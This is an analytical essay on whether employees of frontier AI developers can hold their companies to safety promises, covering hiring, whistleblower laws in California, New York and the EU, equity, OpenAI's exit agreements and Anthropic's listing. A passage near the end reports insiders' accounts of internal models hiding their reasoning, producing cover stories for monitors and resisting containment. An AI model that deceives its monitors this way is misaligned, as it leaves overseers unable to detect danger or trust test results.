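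Dario Amodei said that Meta had tried hard to recruit from Anthropic but had hired far fewer people from it than from other companies. He said some of his employees "wouldn't even talk to Mark Zuckerberg", Meta's chief executive. Amodei also refused to raise anyone's pay in response. Anthropic assigns each recruit to a level that determines their pay, and he thought it unfair to pay one person ten times more than an equally skilled colleague because Meta happened to pick them. Burleigh (2025), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says his employees are refusing Zuckerberg’s $100 million*, quotes him calling the episode "a unifying moment for the company" and saying that money can't buy what Meta was after, which was alignment with the mission.

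Burleigh counts at least seven people from OpenAI who accepted Meta's offers, and Shibu names Joel Pobar, a software engineer who left Anthropic. The refusals are harder to count because Amodei didn't name the people involved or say how many offers Meta had made, how large they were or what conditions they carried. He also had an obvious interest in reporting refusals. Sam Altman similarly said that none of OpenAI's best people had accepted.

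Even a complete list of refusals wouldn't show how many people stayed for the sake of safety. They may have liked their colleagues, or thought Anthropic had better models. Some may have disliked Meta and might have accepted the same money from another company. A researcher who already has several million dollars may not care much about having more.

Shares make it even harder to tell how much pay a researcher gives up. Burleigh describes Anthropic as a $61.5 billion company, but by the time Amodei spoke about the offers it was close to raising money at a valuation of $170 billion, according to Shibu. Suppose a researcher holds shares worth $10 million at the lower valuation, and a rival offers her a package worth $25 million to replace them. If she refuses, she appears to give up $15 million for the mission. But at the higher valuation her shares are worth about $27.6 million, so she is $2.6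 million better off staying. If she thinks there is an even chance that the new valuation will go through, and that her shares will otherwise stay at $10 million, their expected value is $18.8 million. She then gives up $6.2 million by staying, less than half of the apparent $15 million.

The same reasoning could apply to a $100 million offer. To match it, the researcher's $10 million in shares would have to grow tenfold, which would require Anthropic to be worth $615 billion. Nobody could have counted on that in the summer of 2025, but a year later Anthropic was worth nearly $1 trillion. At that price, her shares would have been worth about $160 million, ignoring tax and the effect of the company issuing new shares. Someone very optimistic about Anthropic could have turned Meta down for purely financial reasons.

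A researcher can believe both that Anthropic will make AI safer and that it will make her rich. As long as both seem true, she doesn't have to choose between safety and money, so her decision to stay doesn't show how she would react if Anthropic broke a safety promise while its shares kept rising.

### Asking candidates about the money

Anthropic uses its culture interview to try to find out whether candidates would give up pay for safety. One applicant told Axios that the interview included a question about Anthropic's stock going to zero because the company had abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons. Others remembered milder questions about choosing safety over revenue, perhaps because Anthropic suggests questions to its interviewers but doesn't fully script them. Interviewers also ask about a moral dilemma the candidate has faced.

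The question seems to be fairly new. Two former employees said it was not previously part of the process, and posts on Blind, a website where people discuss their workplaces anonymously, suggest that candidates were getting it by 2025. One poster said they had admitted they wouldn't be happy if the stock went to zero, and that the interviewer "didn't seem to like that answer".

Candidates lose nothing by giving a different answer, and some already pay thousands of dollars for coaching or practice interviews. The head of one interview-preparation company argued that the expense makes sense if it raises someone's salary by $200,000.

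Suppose 30% of applicants really care about safety and 95% of them pass the interview. If 60% of the other applicants also pass, about 40% of those who pass will be committed, a useful improvement on 30%. If coaching raises the others' pass rate to 85%, the committed share falls to about 32%, and the interview achieves almost nothing.

Even an honest answer covers only part of what matters for enforcement. The question is about a company that gives up its ambitions for the sake of safety, so the answers could help Anthropic avoid hiring researchers who would leave during a pause (m in the extended enforcement condition). But a candidate who would accept that loss calmly might be just as calm if Anthropic broke its promise. To learn about n, an interviewer would have to ask what the candidate would do if the company chose the money.

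People online mocked Amodei when his reported doubts about newer employees' motives became public. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic pays AI's biggest salaries*, the engineer Gergely Orosz pointed out that Anthropic reportedly pays more than any other AI company, including OpenAI. High pay attracts people whether or not they care about the mission, and once every leading developer can pay millions, it becomes very difficult to tell who does. The Next Web adds that some researchers wanted to secure shares before their employer went public, which would have made Anthropic attractive in 2026 regardless of its mission.

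The best retention figures don't cover these newer employees. SignalFire's 80% retention rate covers people Anthropic hired between 2021 and early 2023, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. They joined when the company was small and its shares were a much riskier bet. They are probably more committed than average, and Anthropic's rapid growth since then has made them a much smaller part of its staff.

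Growth can raise n and still weaken enforcement. Suppose 60% of a developer's 200 researchers would react to a breach, and the developer then hires 1,800 more, of whom only 10% would. The number who would react rises from 120 to 300, but their share of the staff falls from 60% to 15%. If the developer's gain from a breach is proportional to its size, that gain grows tenfold, while the expected loss from staff reactions grows only to two and a half times what it was. A breach that staff could once have prevented may now be profitable.

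### A test that costs something

A better test would tie people's answers to their actual pay. If researchers could negotiate their salaries, a developer could copy Burbano's experiment by telling a random half of its candidates about its safety promises and seeing whether that half asked for less than the others. Anthropic can't do this because its pay levels are fixed, and candidates can only accept or refuse. SignalFire gives Anthropic's acceptance rate as 95%, so the company is probably offering most candidates more than it would take to hire them, and it can't tell which of them would have come for less.

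Stern's method would work better. An independent researcher could collect all the offers people received from AI developers and check whether they chose a safer employer over a better-paying one. The researcher would also have to ask what each person expected any shares offered to be worth, preferably before they chose. Otherwise, anyone who picked a fast-growing company for its shares would appear to have sacrificed pay for safety.

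A developer could also give new employees a choice between two contracts for the same job. One might pay $500,000 a year, and the other $450,000, with the remaining $50,000 going to an outside group that tests the developer's models and publishes the results. People might choose the second just to impress their boss, so an outsider would have to run the scheme and keep the choices secret. Carpenter and Gong dealt with the same problem by identifying students only by their postal box numbers. The developer could also copy their use of a lottery to carry out only a few of the choices, which would make the test cheaper but also make it easier for employees to choose the lower salary.

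This would measure how much people value safety rather than what they would do after a breach. To show what they would do, researchers could make a binding pledge. Each would name a specific promise, such as testing every model before release, and agree to give away a large sum if they still worked for the developer six months after an independent judge ruled that it had broken that promise. Signers would have to pay only if they stayed, so those who intended to leave could sign easily. The developer could use the number of signatures as a minimum estimate of how many people it would lose, and the pledge would make their threat to leave more believable.

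## Whether staff can see a breach and speak about it

Staff can't react to a broken safety promise unless they hear about it. In the enforcement condition, q is the chance that they do, and it is 50% in most of the examples so far. For staff to hear about a breach, someone has to be able to see it and then tell colleagues who can't.

Suppose each person who sees a breach has a 10% chance of telling others, whatever the rest do. If k people see it, the chance that at least one of them talks is

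q = 1 − 0.9ᵏ

If two people know, q is 19%, and the bound in the earlier example with thirty researchers falls from 12 to 4.6. If five know, q is 41% and the bound is 9.8. If twenty know, q is 88% and the bound rises to 21.1. A developer that wants to hide a breach can therefore limit the number of witnesses as well as discourage them from talking. Witnesses may also influence one another. If the five either all talk or all keep quiet, with the same 10% chance of talking, q drops from 41% to 10% and the bound to 2.4.

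### What staff can see

The people who carry out a developer's safety framework know far more about it than anyone else. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) lists customers, rivals and governments among those who can't easily tell whether a company is following its framework. The list also includes the company's own senior managers, its board, and employees with limited visibility.

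What an employee can see depends on the promise. The people who test a model for dangerous abilities know what it did, how long they had, and which tests they skipped, while outsiders see only the developer's published summary. Members of a safety team know when they can't get the computing power they ask for, as OpenAI's Superalignment team found, but few people have the figures needed to work out what share of the company's total the team received. A model's release is public, but perhaps only a dozen people know that executives overruled a recommendation to delay it.

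Some breaches are visible only to someone who knows two separate facts. Suppose a developer has promised to stop training if a test result crosses a threshold. Hundreds of engineers can see that training is continuing, but only a handful of testers know that the result crossed the threshold. If the testers can't discuss their results and don't know the training schedule, perhaps nobody below the executives will realise that the company has broken its promise.

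Vague wording makes breaches harder to recognise, even for people with all the facts. Homewood and colleagues point out that OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework described its own risk thresholds as "speculative", and that a reviewer might have to report that compliance with such a document is impossible to determine. An employee has the same difficulty, and a manager can answer a complaint by interpreting the promise differently. Stelling and colleagues found that several developers also measure acceptable risk against what their competitors are doing, so an employee might need to know about a rival's model to tell whether their own company had kept its promise.

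Homewood and colleagues recommend replacing optional clauses with conditional ones. For instance, a developer that has written that it "may" consult outside experts could instead state the conditions under which it must. A junior employee could then check whether those conditions had been met without challenging an executive's judgment.

### The right-to-warn letter

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI developers published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024). Eleven came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Six of the eight former employees gave their names, but only one of the five current employees did, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. The six who signed anonymously were all from OpenAI. These numbers are small, but they fit the signers' statement that some of them feared retaliation.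 Three of the field's best-known scientists, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed the letter.

The signers argued that developers know a great deal about their models' dangers and the weaknesses of their safeguards, but have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight. Until governments supervised these companies effectively, current and former employees were among the few people who could hold them to account. But broad confidentiality agreements stopped those employees from raising concerns with anyone except the company.

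They wrote that ordinary whistleblower law didn't solve this problem because it focuses on illegal activity, and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. In 2024, a researcher who revealed that a developer had rushed a promised safety test might not have been reporting anything illegal.

The letter asked developers to give up agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and not to punish critics by interfering with their vested benefits. It asked for a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. The signers also wanted developers to support open criticism, including in public, as long as staff protected trade secrets. Their boldest request was that developers not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed. They accepted that staff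 should first use an adequate private process if one existed, but wanted staff to be free to go straight to the public until then.

### What the law protects

In a June 2025 report requested by California's governor, Bommasani and colleagues recommended clear whistleblower protections as a way to learn more than developers disclose. The California Legislature passed SB 53 that September. The bill addressed the letter's complaint in part by making more conduct illegal, since a large developer that breaks a promise in its published framework now also breaks the law.

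This matters because California already protected any employee who reports a suspected violation of the law to a government agency or to a manager. As Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains, that protection now extends to anyone at a large developer who has reasonable cause to believe that it isn't following its framework. (In January 2026, the Institute knew of only one company, OpenAI, that publicly met the law's definition of a large developer, though Anthropic had also written a framework for the law.)

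A smaller group, those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, can also report dangers that involve no violation. The law calls them covered employees. The danger must be one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It must also come from a model that gives expert help with weapons of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control.

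The Institute criticises this part of the law as uncertain. A court might decide that "covered employees" includes everyone who works on information security, or only a few members of the safety team. Nobody can predict the death toll of a new kind of accident well enough to know whether it would pass 50. Contractors get no protection, although developers often hire them to test models.

An employee who suffers retaliation has fairly strong remedies in court. The employee needs to show only that the report contributed to the punishment, and the developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same without the report. A judge can order the developer to stop retaliating while the case continues, and must consider whether the retaliation would frighten other covered employees. An employee who wins can recover damages and legal fees. The state's own fine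 for retaliation is at most $10,000, which is negligible for a large developer.

New York's original RAISE Act would have gone further by protecting contractors and corporate officers as well as employees, but lawmakers removed the whole section in March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). They also cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

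The state's general whistleblower law fills much of the gap. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Significantly Expands Whistleblower Protections Under Section 740* (2022) explains that the law protects employees who tell a supervisor or a public body about anything they reasonably believe is illegal or poses a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". The New York State Department of Labor's *Notice of Employee Rights, Protections, and Obligations Under Labor Law Section 740* states that the law also covers former employees and independent contractors. Someone who wins a case can get their job and lost pay back.

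The text published by the New York State Senate takes effect in January 2027. From then on, a large developer that departs from its own framework will be breaking New York law, and its staff in New York will be able to report it under these general rules. They can already report a serious danger to a single person, whereas for a covered employee in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, the danger must threaten more than 50 people.

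The European Union's AI Office, which supervises the most capable models, runs an online reporting tool. Employees, contractors and suppliers can use it, according to AIWI, an organisation that advises AI whistleblowers. At first they had to rely on the Office's promise of confidentiality. From 2 August 2026, the EU's Whistleblower Directive would protect people who report breaches of the AI Act, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. The AI Office began enforcing the Act that day, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

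The Directive protects people whose contracts fall under EU law, and each member state provides its own remedies. A researcher in California can send the AI Office a report, but she can't count on the Directive's protection if her employer fires her for it. A broken promise matters to the Office only if it also breaches the Act. That may often be the case, because developers that sign the Act's code of practice have to give the Office a safety framework that meets set criteria.

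The proposal closest to the letter's argument is the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which three Republican and three Democratic senators introduced in the US Senate in May 2025. It is not yet law. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who tell their superiors, regulators or Congress about a violation of federal law, or about a failure to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger" from AI, even if that failure broke no law. An employee who won a case under the act would get their job back, twice the pay they had lost, and compensation. No contract could waive these rights or force the employee into arbitration first.

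In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, the bill's main sponsor, Chuck Grassley, welcomed a letter of support from 22 groups. But according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*, the bill was still in its first committee in June 2026. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

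The table applies the American rules to four ways of breaking or weakening a promise. It assumes the employee has good grounds for the report. A court might read the laws differently.

| What the developer does | California | New York, from January 2027 | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skips a test that its legally required framework promises | Any employee can report it | Any employee or contractor can report it | Only if this leaves a serious danger unaddressed |
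| Withholds computing power that it promised in a blog post | Only covered employees, and only for a catastrophic danger | Only if this creates a serious danger | Only if this leaves a serious danger unaddressed |
| Falsely claims to have kept a promise about catastrophic risk | Any employee can report it | Any employee or contractor can report it | Only if this breaks federal law or leaves a serious danger unaddressed |
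| Openly loosens its framework and publishes its reasons | Only covered employees, and only for a catastrophic danger | Only if this creates a serious danger | Only if this leaves a serious danger unaddressed |

The table covers false claims because both state laws forbid materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A developer might therefore break a voluntary promise lawfully but give its staff something to report by claiming to have kept it.

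These laws raise q less than they seem to. Staff pressure depends on colleagues learning about a breach, but a protected report goes to managers or officials. California exempts such reports from its public records law, and the attorney general will publish only anonymised totals, starting in January 2027. An employee's report could therefore lead to a $1 million fine before colleagues who would have objected hear of the breach. The threat of that fine still adds to the developer's expected loss.

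SB 53 may help information spread among staff. The Institute points out that employees can go to the authorities if they believe a developer has failed to report a critical safety incident. This gives the developer a reason to tell staff about the incidents it has reported, so that nobody reports them again by mistake.

### How far developers and lawmakers met the letter's requests

Developers acted first, and voluntarily, to limit agreements that forbid criticism. OpenAI started releasing former staff from its non-disparagement terms in May 2024, shortly before the letter appeared. In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised not to use such terms in ways that discouraged people from raising safety concerns publicly. SB 53 now forbids contracts that stop covered employees from making protected reports, but an interview with a newspaper doesn't count as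 a protected report.

California law provides part of the anonymous process. Large developers must let covered employees report dangers and violations anonymously within the company, and must update the person who made the report every month on what the company is doing about it. Officers and directors must see the reports at least once a quarter, except for any whom the report accuses. Despite its title, *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) welcomed the secure channel and the requirement to post employees' rights in the workplace.

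The letter's signers had gone further, asking for verifiable anonymity and an independent organisation that could receive reports. Under SB 53, the developer runs its own channel, although employees can also call a state hotline. The Institute also found that an employee needs only good faith to use the internal channel, but needs reasonable cause to claim protection from retaliation. A researcher who reports a hunch in good faith and loses her anonymity may therefore have no case under that part of the law. And if only three people saw a test result, their manager may be able to guess who complained even if the report is anonymous.

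An internal report also has to reach somebody who can act on it. Stelling and colleagues found little about such people in the twelve safety frameworks they scored in December 2025. The median score on risk governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them, was 20%, although a company that combined the best practices of all twelve would have scored 75%. Seven frameworks scored zero on internal audit, and only Anthropic's described anything like a dedicated executive risk officer in detail. The frameworks were also often unclear about who could veto a decision. An employee who read one would often not learn whom to tell about a breach.

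No American law requires developers to support open criticism, so support for it depends on each company's culture. In September 2026, two team leads at Anthropic publicly backed parts of Jacob Coxon's criticism under their own names while still working there, whereas four OpenAI employees signed the 2024 letter anonymously. But the Anthropic employees were discussing the general dangers of AI, which their chief executive has also warned about. Revealing that the company had skipped a particular test would be much riskier.

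In the United States, SB 53, New York's general whistleblower law and the federal bill protect people who report confidential information to officials or within the company, but not people who give it to a journalist. The EU's Directive protects public disclosure in some circumstances, for example when the authorities have failed to act on an earlier report in time. The AI Office normally has three months to give feedback, or six in exceptional cases. A researcher with an EU contract has something close to what the letter's signers asked for, if the information concerns a breach of the AI Act.

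### Why staff keep quiet in front of reviewers

Outside reviewers give staff another way to speak about a breach, and six developers agreed in 2026 to hire outside auditors. Homewood and colleagues cite research suggesting that employees sometimes tell reviewers about problems they have not raised with senior management, but also expect many employees to withhold or alter what they know.

Some employees will fear punishment from their colleagues as well as their managers. Others will doubt that speaking up would change anything. Highly paid staff have a lot to lose, and those with confidentiality agreements may not know what they are allowed to tell a reviewer. Managers also have a legal reason to prefer that nobody brings up a danger. If a review shows that the developer knew about it and did nothing, a court could later treat this as evidence of negligence.

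Employees can also decide together to stay silent. Homewood and colleagues describe a study in which employees behaved dishonestly together when they shared a reward, and suggest that shared rewards at an AI developer, such as a model's release or a rise in the company's value, could have the same effect. If so, five witnesses may behave more like one. The chance that a breach comes out would be nearer to 10% than to 41%, and adding witnesses would hardly raise it.

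An auditor may be too lenient with a large client it wants to keep. Homewood and colleagues recommend private interviews, anonymous surveys, and clear instructions from management about what staff may disclose. These measures require few resources, but a manager who wanted to hide something could easily leave them out.

A review strengthens staff pressure most if employees can read it. Homewood and colleagues suggest giving them a lightly redacted version that they promise to keep confidential. Suppose five people know about a breach, each with an independent 10% chance of talking, and a reviewer has a 60% chance of finding it independently. If staff can read the review, q rises from 41% to 76%, and the bound from 9.8 to 18.3. If only the board reads it, q stays at 41% unless a director talks. In the most minimal arrangement Homewood and colleagues describe, the company announces only that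 a review took place.

### What reaches the press anyway

Many people at AI developers talk to journalists without legal protection. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report published in November, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed their companies' strongest unreleased models could be released safely. These models had been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, and others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether. Researchers and other employees told Mills they feared that executives would choose profits over safety, and several thought executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

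OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and pointed out that the company had delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security. The spokesperson added that "we may slow down or hold back even when it costs us". Nobody could catch Anthropic breaking that promise, because "may" also allows it not to slow down or hold back.

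Mills's sources revealed a widespread worry, which is easier to expose than a particular breach. If 500 people share a worry and 5% of them are willing to talk to a reporter, the reporter can find about 25 sources. If only two people know that the company skipped a test, and they are just as willing to talk, the chance that at least one does is just under 10%. The Axios report fits this pattern. It describes the mood inside the companies and the kinds of behaviour that alarm researchers, but does not identify a specific safety promise that either company had broken.

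Press reports spread information among staff, unlike confidential reports to officials. An employee at OpenAI who had kept her fears to herself could learn from Axios that many of her colleagues shared them. If one of them later told her about a breach, she would have more reason to think others would object too.

Staff may soon be almost the only people who can see what the strongest models do. Mills reports that insiders were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use. If they did, customers would have no chance to notice a problem. SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring a large developer to cover the risks of internal use in its framework and to send the state regular summaries of its assessments of those risks. But the developer writes the summaries, so officials would still need someone inside to tell them if one was misleading.

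Even staff may be unable to tell when a developer has broken its promise. According to Mills's sources, the most advanced internal models have sometimes hidden their reasoning or produced cover stories to satisfy the people monitoring them. If a developer has promised to pause when a model becomes too dangerous, and the model conceals what it can do, the testers may honestly report that it is safe. The company would then keep training without anyone knowing about the breach, and q would be zero even if staff were completely free to speak.

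## What equity does to the threat of leaving

A researcher who learns of a breach and is free to talk about it may still have to give up a fortune to resign. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) reports that the staff options and restricted stock units (shares handed over as they vest) in Anthropic's final prospectus were worth an average of $43.9 million per worker at the November 2026 listing price. Holdings varied widely. Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, cites an estimate that up to 2,800 employees held more than $10 million, and 600 early ones more than $100 million. Anthropic had about 5,300 staff, so the typical holding was probably nearer $10 million than $44 million.

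### How shares hold people back

Employees who leave lose their unvested shares, whatever their reason for going, so the vesting schedule affects when they leave. If $1 million of shares vests once a year, waiting one more day can be worth $1 million, but if the same amount vests monthly, waiting that day can be worth only about $83,000. If a developer breaks a safety promise shortly before an annual vesting date, researchers may therefore wait weeks to resign, and some of their anger may have faded by then.

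A developer can increase the penalty for leaving with a retention grant, an extra award that vests only if the employee stays. OpenAI reportedly offered $20 million or more in extra equity to stop people from joining Safe Superintelligence. After breaking a safety promise, a developer could use retention grants to keep the few people it needs most and let the others leave.

Staff who can't sell their vested shares depend on the company's goodwill, even after they leave. In July 2026 Ho, a former OpenAI researcher who had just started a company, told Fortune (2026) that he was "stressing about what's going to happen" to his vested OpenAI shares, which made up a huge proportion of his net worth. Shares like these give people a reason to be careful about what they say before they resign and for years afterwards.

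Employees with shares also lose money when the price falls, even if they have no intention of leaving. Anthropic's shares closed at $97.17 on their first day of trading and $88.30 on their second, which cut the value of the average employee's holding by about $4.7 million. Anthropic hadn't paused anything, but employees who saw that drop can imagine what a long delay to an important model might do to the price. This is one reason critics expect staff with shares to resent a pause.

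A developer's carelessness can also lower its share price, so shares give staff some reason to want caution. That reason is weak because a share can't fall below zero. Suppose that skipping a promised test would raise a company's value by 5% but create a 2% chance of an accident that bankrupts it. On average, shareholders would gain almost 3%. The accident could do far more harm to the public than the shares were ever worth, and the share price would not reflect that extra harm.

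### OpenAI's exit papers

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, revealed that OpenAI had used vested shares to keep former employees quiet. Piper had seen the agreement that the company gave departing employees. According to Piper's description, quoted in *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, it forbade them to criticise OpenAI "for the rest of their lives" or to admit that the agreement existed. Those who refused to sign could lose shares that had already vested. In two cases that Piper reviewed for a second article, employees had seven days to sign before the papers expired.

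A California employment lawyer told Business Insider that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual". Such a threat could change a researcher's decision to leave. If she had $1 million in unvested shares and $2 million in vested ones, resigning would cost her $1 million at most companies. Under OpenAI's terms, she would lose the same $1 million if she promised never to criticise the company, and might lose all $3 million if she didn't.

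Daniel Kokotajlo, who had joined OpenAI as a governance researcher in 2022, refused to sign. He had resigned because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly as it approached artificial general intelligence, and he wanted to remain free to criticise it. TIME put the equity at stake at about $2 million, and Kokotajlo estimated that it made up at least 85% of his family's net worth. He said the family was doing fine, but he didn't know whether the sacrifice had been worth it.

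The day after Piper's first article, Sam Altman apologised. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. He admitted that earlier exit papers had contained a provision about cancelling equity, but said he hadn't known about it and was embarrassed. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, also acknowledged the provision in a message to staff that reached Vox.

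Piper then obtained company documents that made Altman's account harder to believe. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* reported that Altman and other senior executives had signed papers giving OpenAI this power over former employees' equity. The signatures show that the terms had gone through the company's leaders, though they don't prove that Altman had read every clause.

OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity. It also released them from their non-disparagement agreements, except where the agreement bound both sides. Kokotajlo could therefore criticise the company without giving up his shares, but he was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he signed when he joined. Because OpenAI was still a private company, it could also still decide when people sold their shares.

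Altman's claim that OpenAI never took back any vested equity could be true even if the threat worked very well, because a company has no need to punish people who are frightened enough to sign. Their silence also looks the same as that of people who left happily, so it is difficult to know how many critics the threat silenced.

Silencing people who leave can greatly weaken enforcement. In the earlier example, five people see a breach, and each has a 10% chance of telling others. If two of them resign, sign an agreement and keep quiet, the chance that the breach comes out falls from 41% to 27%, and the bound in the enforcement condition falls from 9.8 to 6.5. If the two are instead free to speak after resigning, and each has a 50% chance of doing so, the chance rises to 82% and the bound to 19.6. A strict confidentiality agreement could undo much of this gain, even without a ban on criticism.

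### Tender offers and buybacks

Employees of OpenAI and Anthropic have since turned $14 billion of their paper wealth into cash, *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026) reported in June 2026.

OpenAI's employee share sales have grown quickly. Staff sold $1.5 billion of shares in 2024, $6.6 billion in October 2025 and about $7 billion in a sale completed by August 2026, according to 金融界's *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026). OpenAI had previously invited investors such as Thrive Capital and SoftBank to buy the shares. In 2026 it bought them itself, from both current and former employees, so people in Ho's position may have had a chance to sell within two weeks of when he described his worries.

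These sales also reflect pressure from staff. In the same report, Javier Avalos, who runs the private-market data company Caplight, said that OpenAI's employees had held fully vested shares for some time and that a company at this stage feels pressure to let people sell. The company can ease that pressure with a tender offer and still control the next one.

The prospect of a sale can also delay resignations. If a developer arranges one every year, a researcher who wants to leave may wait for it, especially if she isn't sure former employees can take part. (OpenAI had a tender offer pending during its staff revolt in November 2023.) Once she has sold, she may wait for the next one too, because the price keeps rising. OpenAI's valuation went from $500 billion in the October 2025 sale to $852 billion in the 2026 one. Ignoring the effect of new shares, someone who sold $5 million of stock in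 the first sale missed a gain of about $3.5 million.

Investors reportedly wanted to buy $5 billion to $6 billion of shares from Anthropic's employees in early 2026, but the employees sold less than that, perhaps because they expected a better price after the company went public. Those who chose to keep shares they could have sold left more of their wealth dependent on the company's growth, which may make them less enthusiastic about a promise to slow down.

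### Anthropic's listing

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had filed for a stock-market listing. It priced its shares at $83 on 18 November, above the expected range of $70 to $78 (Krudy, 2026, *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*), and trading began on Nasdaq the next day. OpenAI is still private. It filed confidentially for a listing in June, according to 李 (*IPO前再套现*), but the listing may slip to 2027, according to Сарычева (*OpenAI выкупила акции сотрудников на $7 млрд*).

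Anthropic's lock-up, the period in which insiders can't sell freely, releases shares in stages. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026) reports that current and former employees, along with consultants, officers and directors other than the founders, could sell up to 10% of the group's total locked-up holdings from the first day of trading. If Anthropic applied that limit evenly, an employee with the average $43.9 million could have sold about $4.4 million of it, provided enough had vested.

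According to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026), about 1.3 billion more shares, including some owned by other investors, can come out of the lock-up on 15 December, 5 January, 19 January and 2 February. Another 1.7 billion follow shortly after the company publishes its 2026 results, and the releases continue over the following year.

The delay matters less to enforcement than who controls it. Anthropic has put the dates in a public document instead of setting terms for each sale, and the first release included former employees. Someone who resigns and criticises the company in January should still be able to sell vested shares later if the lock-up's conditions are met. She would have much less reason than Ho did to worry about the company's goodwill.

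The listing gives investors fewer ways to push Anthropic to break its safety promises than a listing would at most companies. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that a special share held by the co-founders' company carries 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, while the Long-Term Benefit Trust can choose a majority of the board. Employees other than the founders receive Class E shares, which have no financial value and carry votes only on "certain limited matters". These shares give staff a small formal say that doesn't depend on their wealth. But the share price can still affect what employees want, even if outside investors can't outvote the founders.

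### Before and after selling

At the listing price, a researcher with the average Anthropic holding would have about $43 million after paying an average of $2.91 a share to exercise her options. A rival might offer her the same salary and $20 million in new shares, the amount OpenAI reportedly offered to keep some of its own researchers. If half of her holding had vested, she would give up $21.5 million in unvested shares by moving, for a net loss of $1.5 million.

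Now suppose that Anthropic is still private, and she thinks that if she leaves over a breach, she has a one-in-five chance of never being able to sell her vested shares. That risk adds $4.3 million to her expected loss, but it disappears once she has sold them. The table also shows what she would lose by joining a nonprofit that tests AI models and pays the same salary but offers no shares. The table ignores tax.

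| Where she goes | Expected loss before selling her vested shares | Loss after selling them |
|---|---|---|
| A rival that offers $20 million in shares | $5.8 million | $1.5 million |
| A nonprofit that offers no shares | $25.8 million | $21.5 million |

Selling reduces the loss from joining the rival by about three-quarters, but the loss from joining the nonprofit by only a sixth. The table probably understates how much the cash helps, because $21.5 million matters less to someone who already has that much. Before the sale, giving up her unvested shares might mean giving up a house and a secure retirement. Afterwards she could afford both, and might care more about working somewhere she trusts than about making a second fortune.

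A typical employee's shares would give her much less reason to stay. If she has $10 million in shares and half are unvested, the rival's offer would leave her $15 million better off. To keep her, Anthropic would have to rely on her belief in its mission or raise her pay.

Making it cheaper to leave doesn't always make the threat stronger. A developer has a reason to keep its promise only if keeping it would persuade people to stay. Suppose F is the money a researcher would lose by leaving, V is what it is worth to her to work for a developer that keeps its promise, W is what the job's mission is worth to her after a breach, and A is everything else that attracts her to leaving, such as time with her family. She stays if the developer keeps its promise as long as F + V is greater than A. She leaves after a breach if F + W is less than A. Her reaction therefore depends on the promise only if

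A − V < F < A − W

If F is above this range, she stays even after a breach, and if F is below it, she leaves even if the developer keeps its word. The next table applies this to two researchers who could both go to the rival, so selling their shares reduces F from 5.8 to 1.5. All amounts are in millions of dollars.

| | V | W | A | Before selling (F = 5.8) | After selling (F = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
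| Committed to the mission | 10 | 2 | 5 | Stays even after a breach | Leaves only after a breach |
| Tired, and waiting to sell | 3 | 0 | 8 | Leaves only after a breach | Leaves either way |

Because of the equity sale, committed researchers can credibly threaten to leave and tired ones no longer can. Whether the sale increases n, the number of researchers who would react to a breach, depends on how many of each the developer employs.

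On the day of the listing, Palazzolo's *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* raised the possibility that many staff would leave. By early December only the first part of the lock-up had ended, so it was too soon to tell. If many people leave in 2027, their reasons will be hard to determine. Outsiders may mistake people who are simply rich and tired for protesters, and managers may find it convenient to assume that protesters are simply rich and tired.

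### Staff who would give the money up

Some researchers seem willing to put safety ahead of their shares. Kokotajlo's refusal is much better evidence of this than candidates' answers in Anthropic's interviews, because he risked most of his family's wealth before he knew that OpenAI would back down. Jacob Coxon also resigned from Anthropic only about two months before the listing, when he could have expected any unvested shares to be worth a lot. We can't infer from these cases how many others stayed because of their equity, since someone who stays for the money has little reason to announce it.

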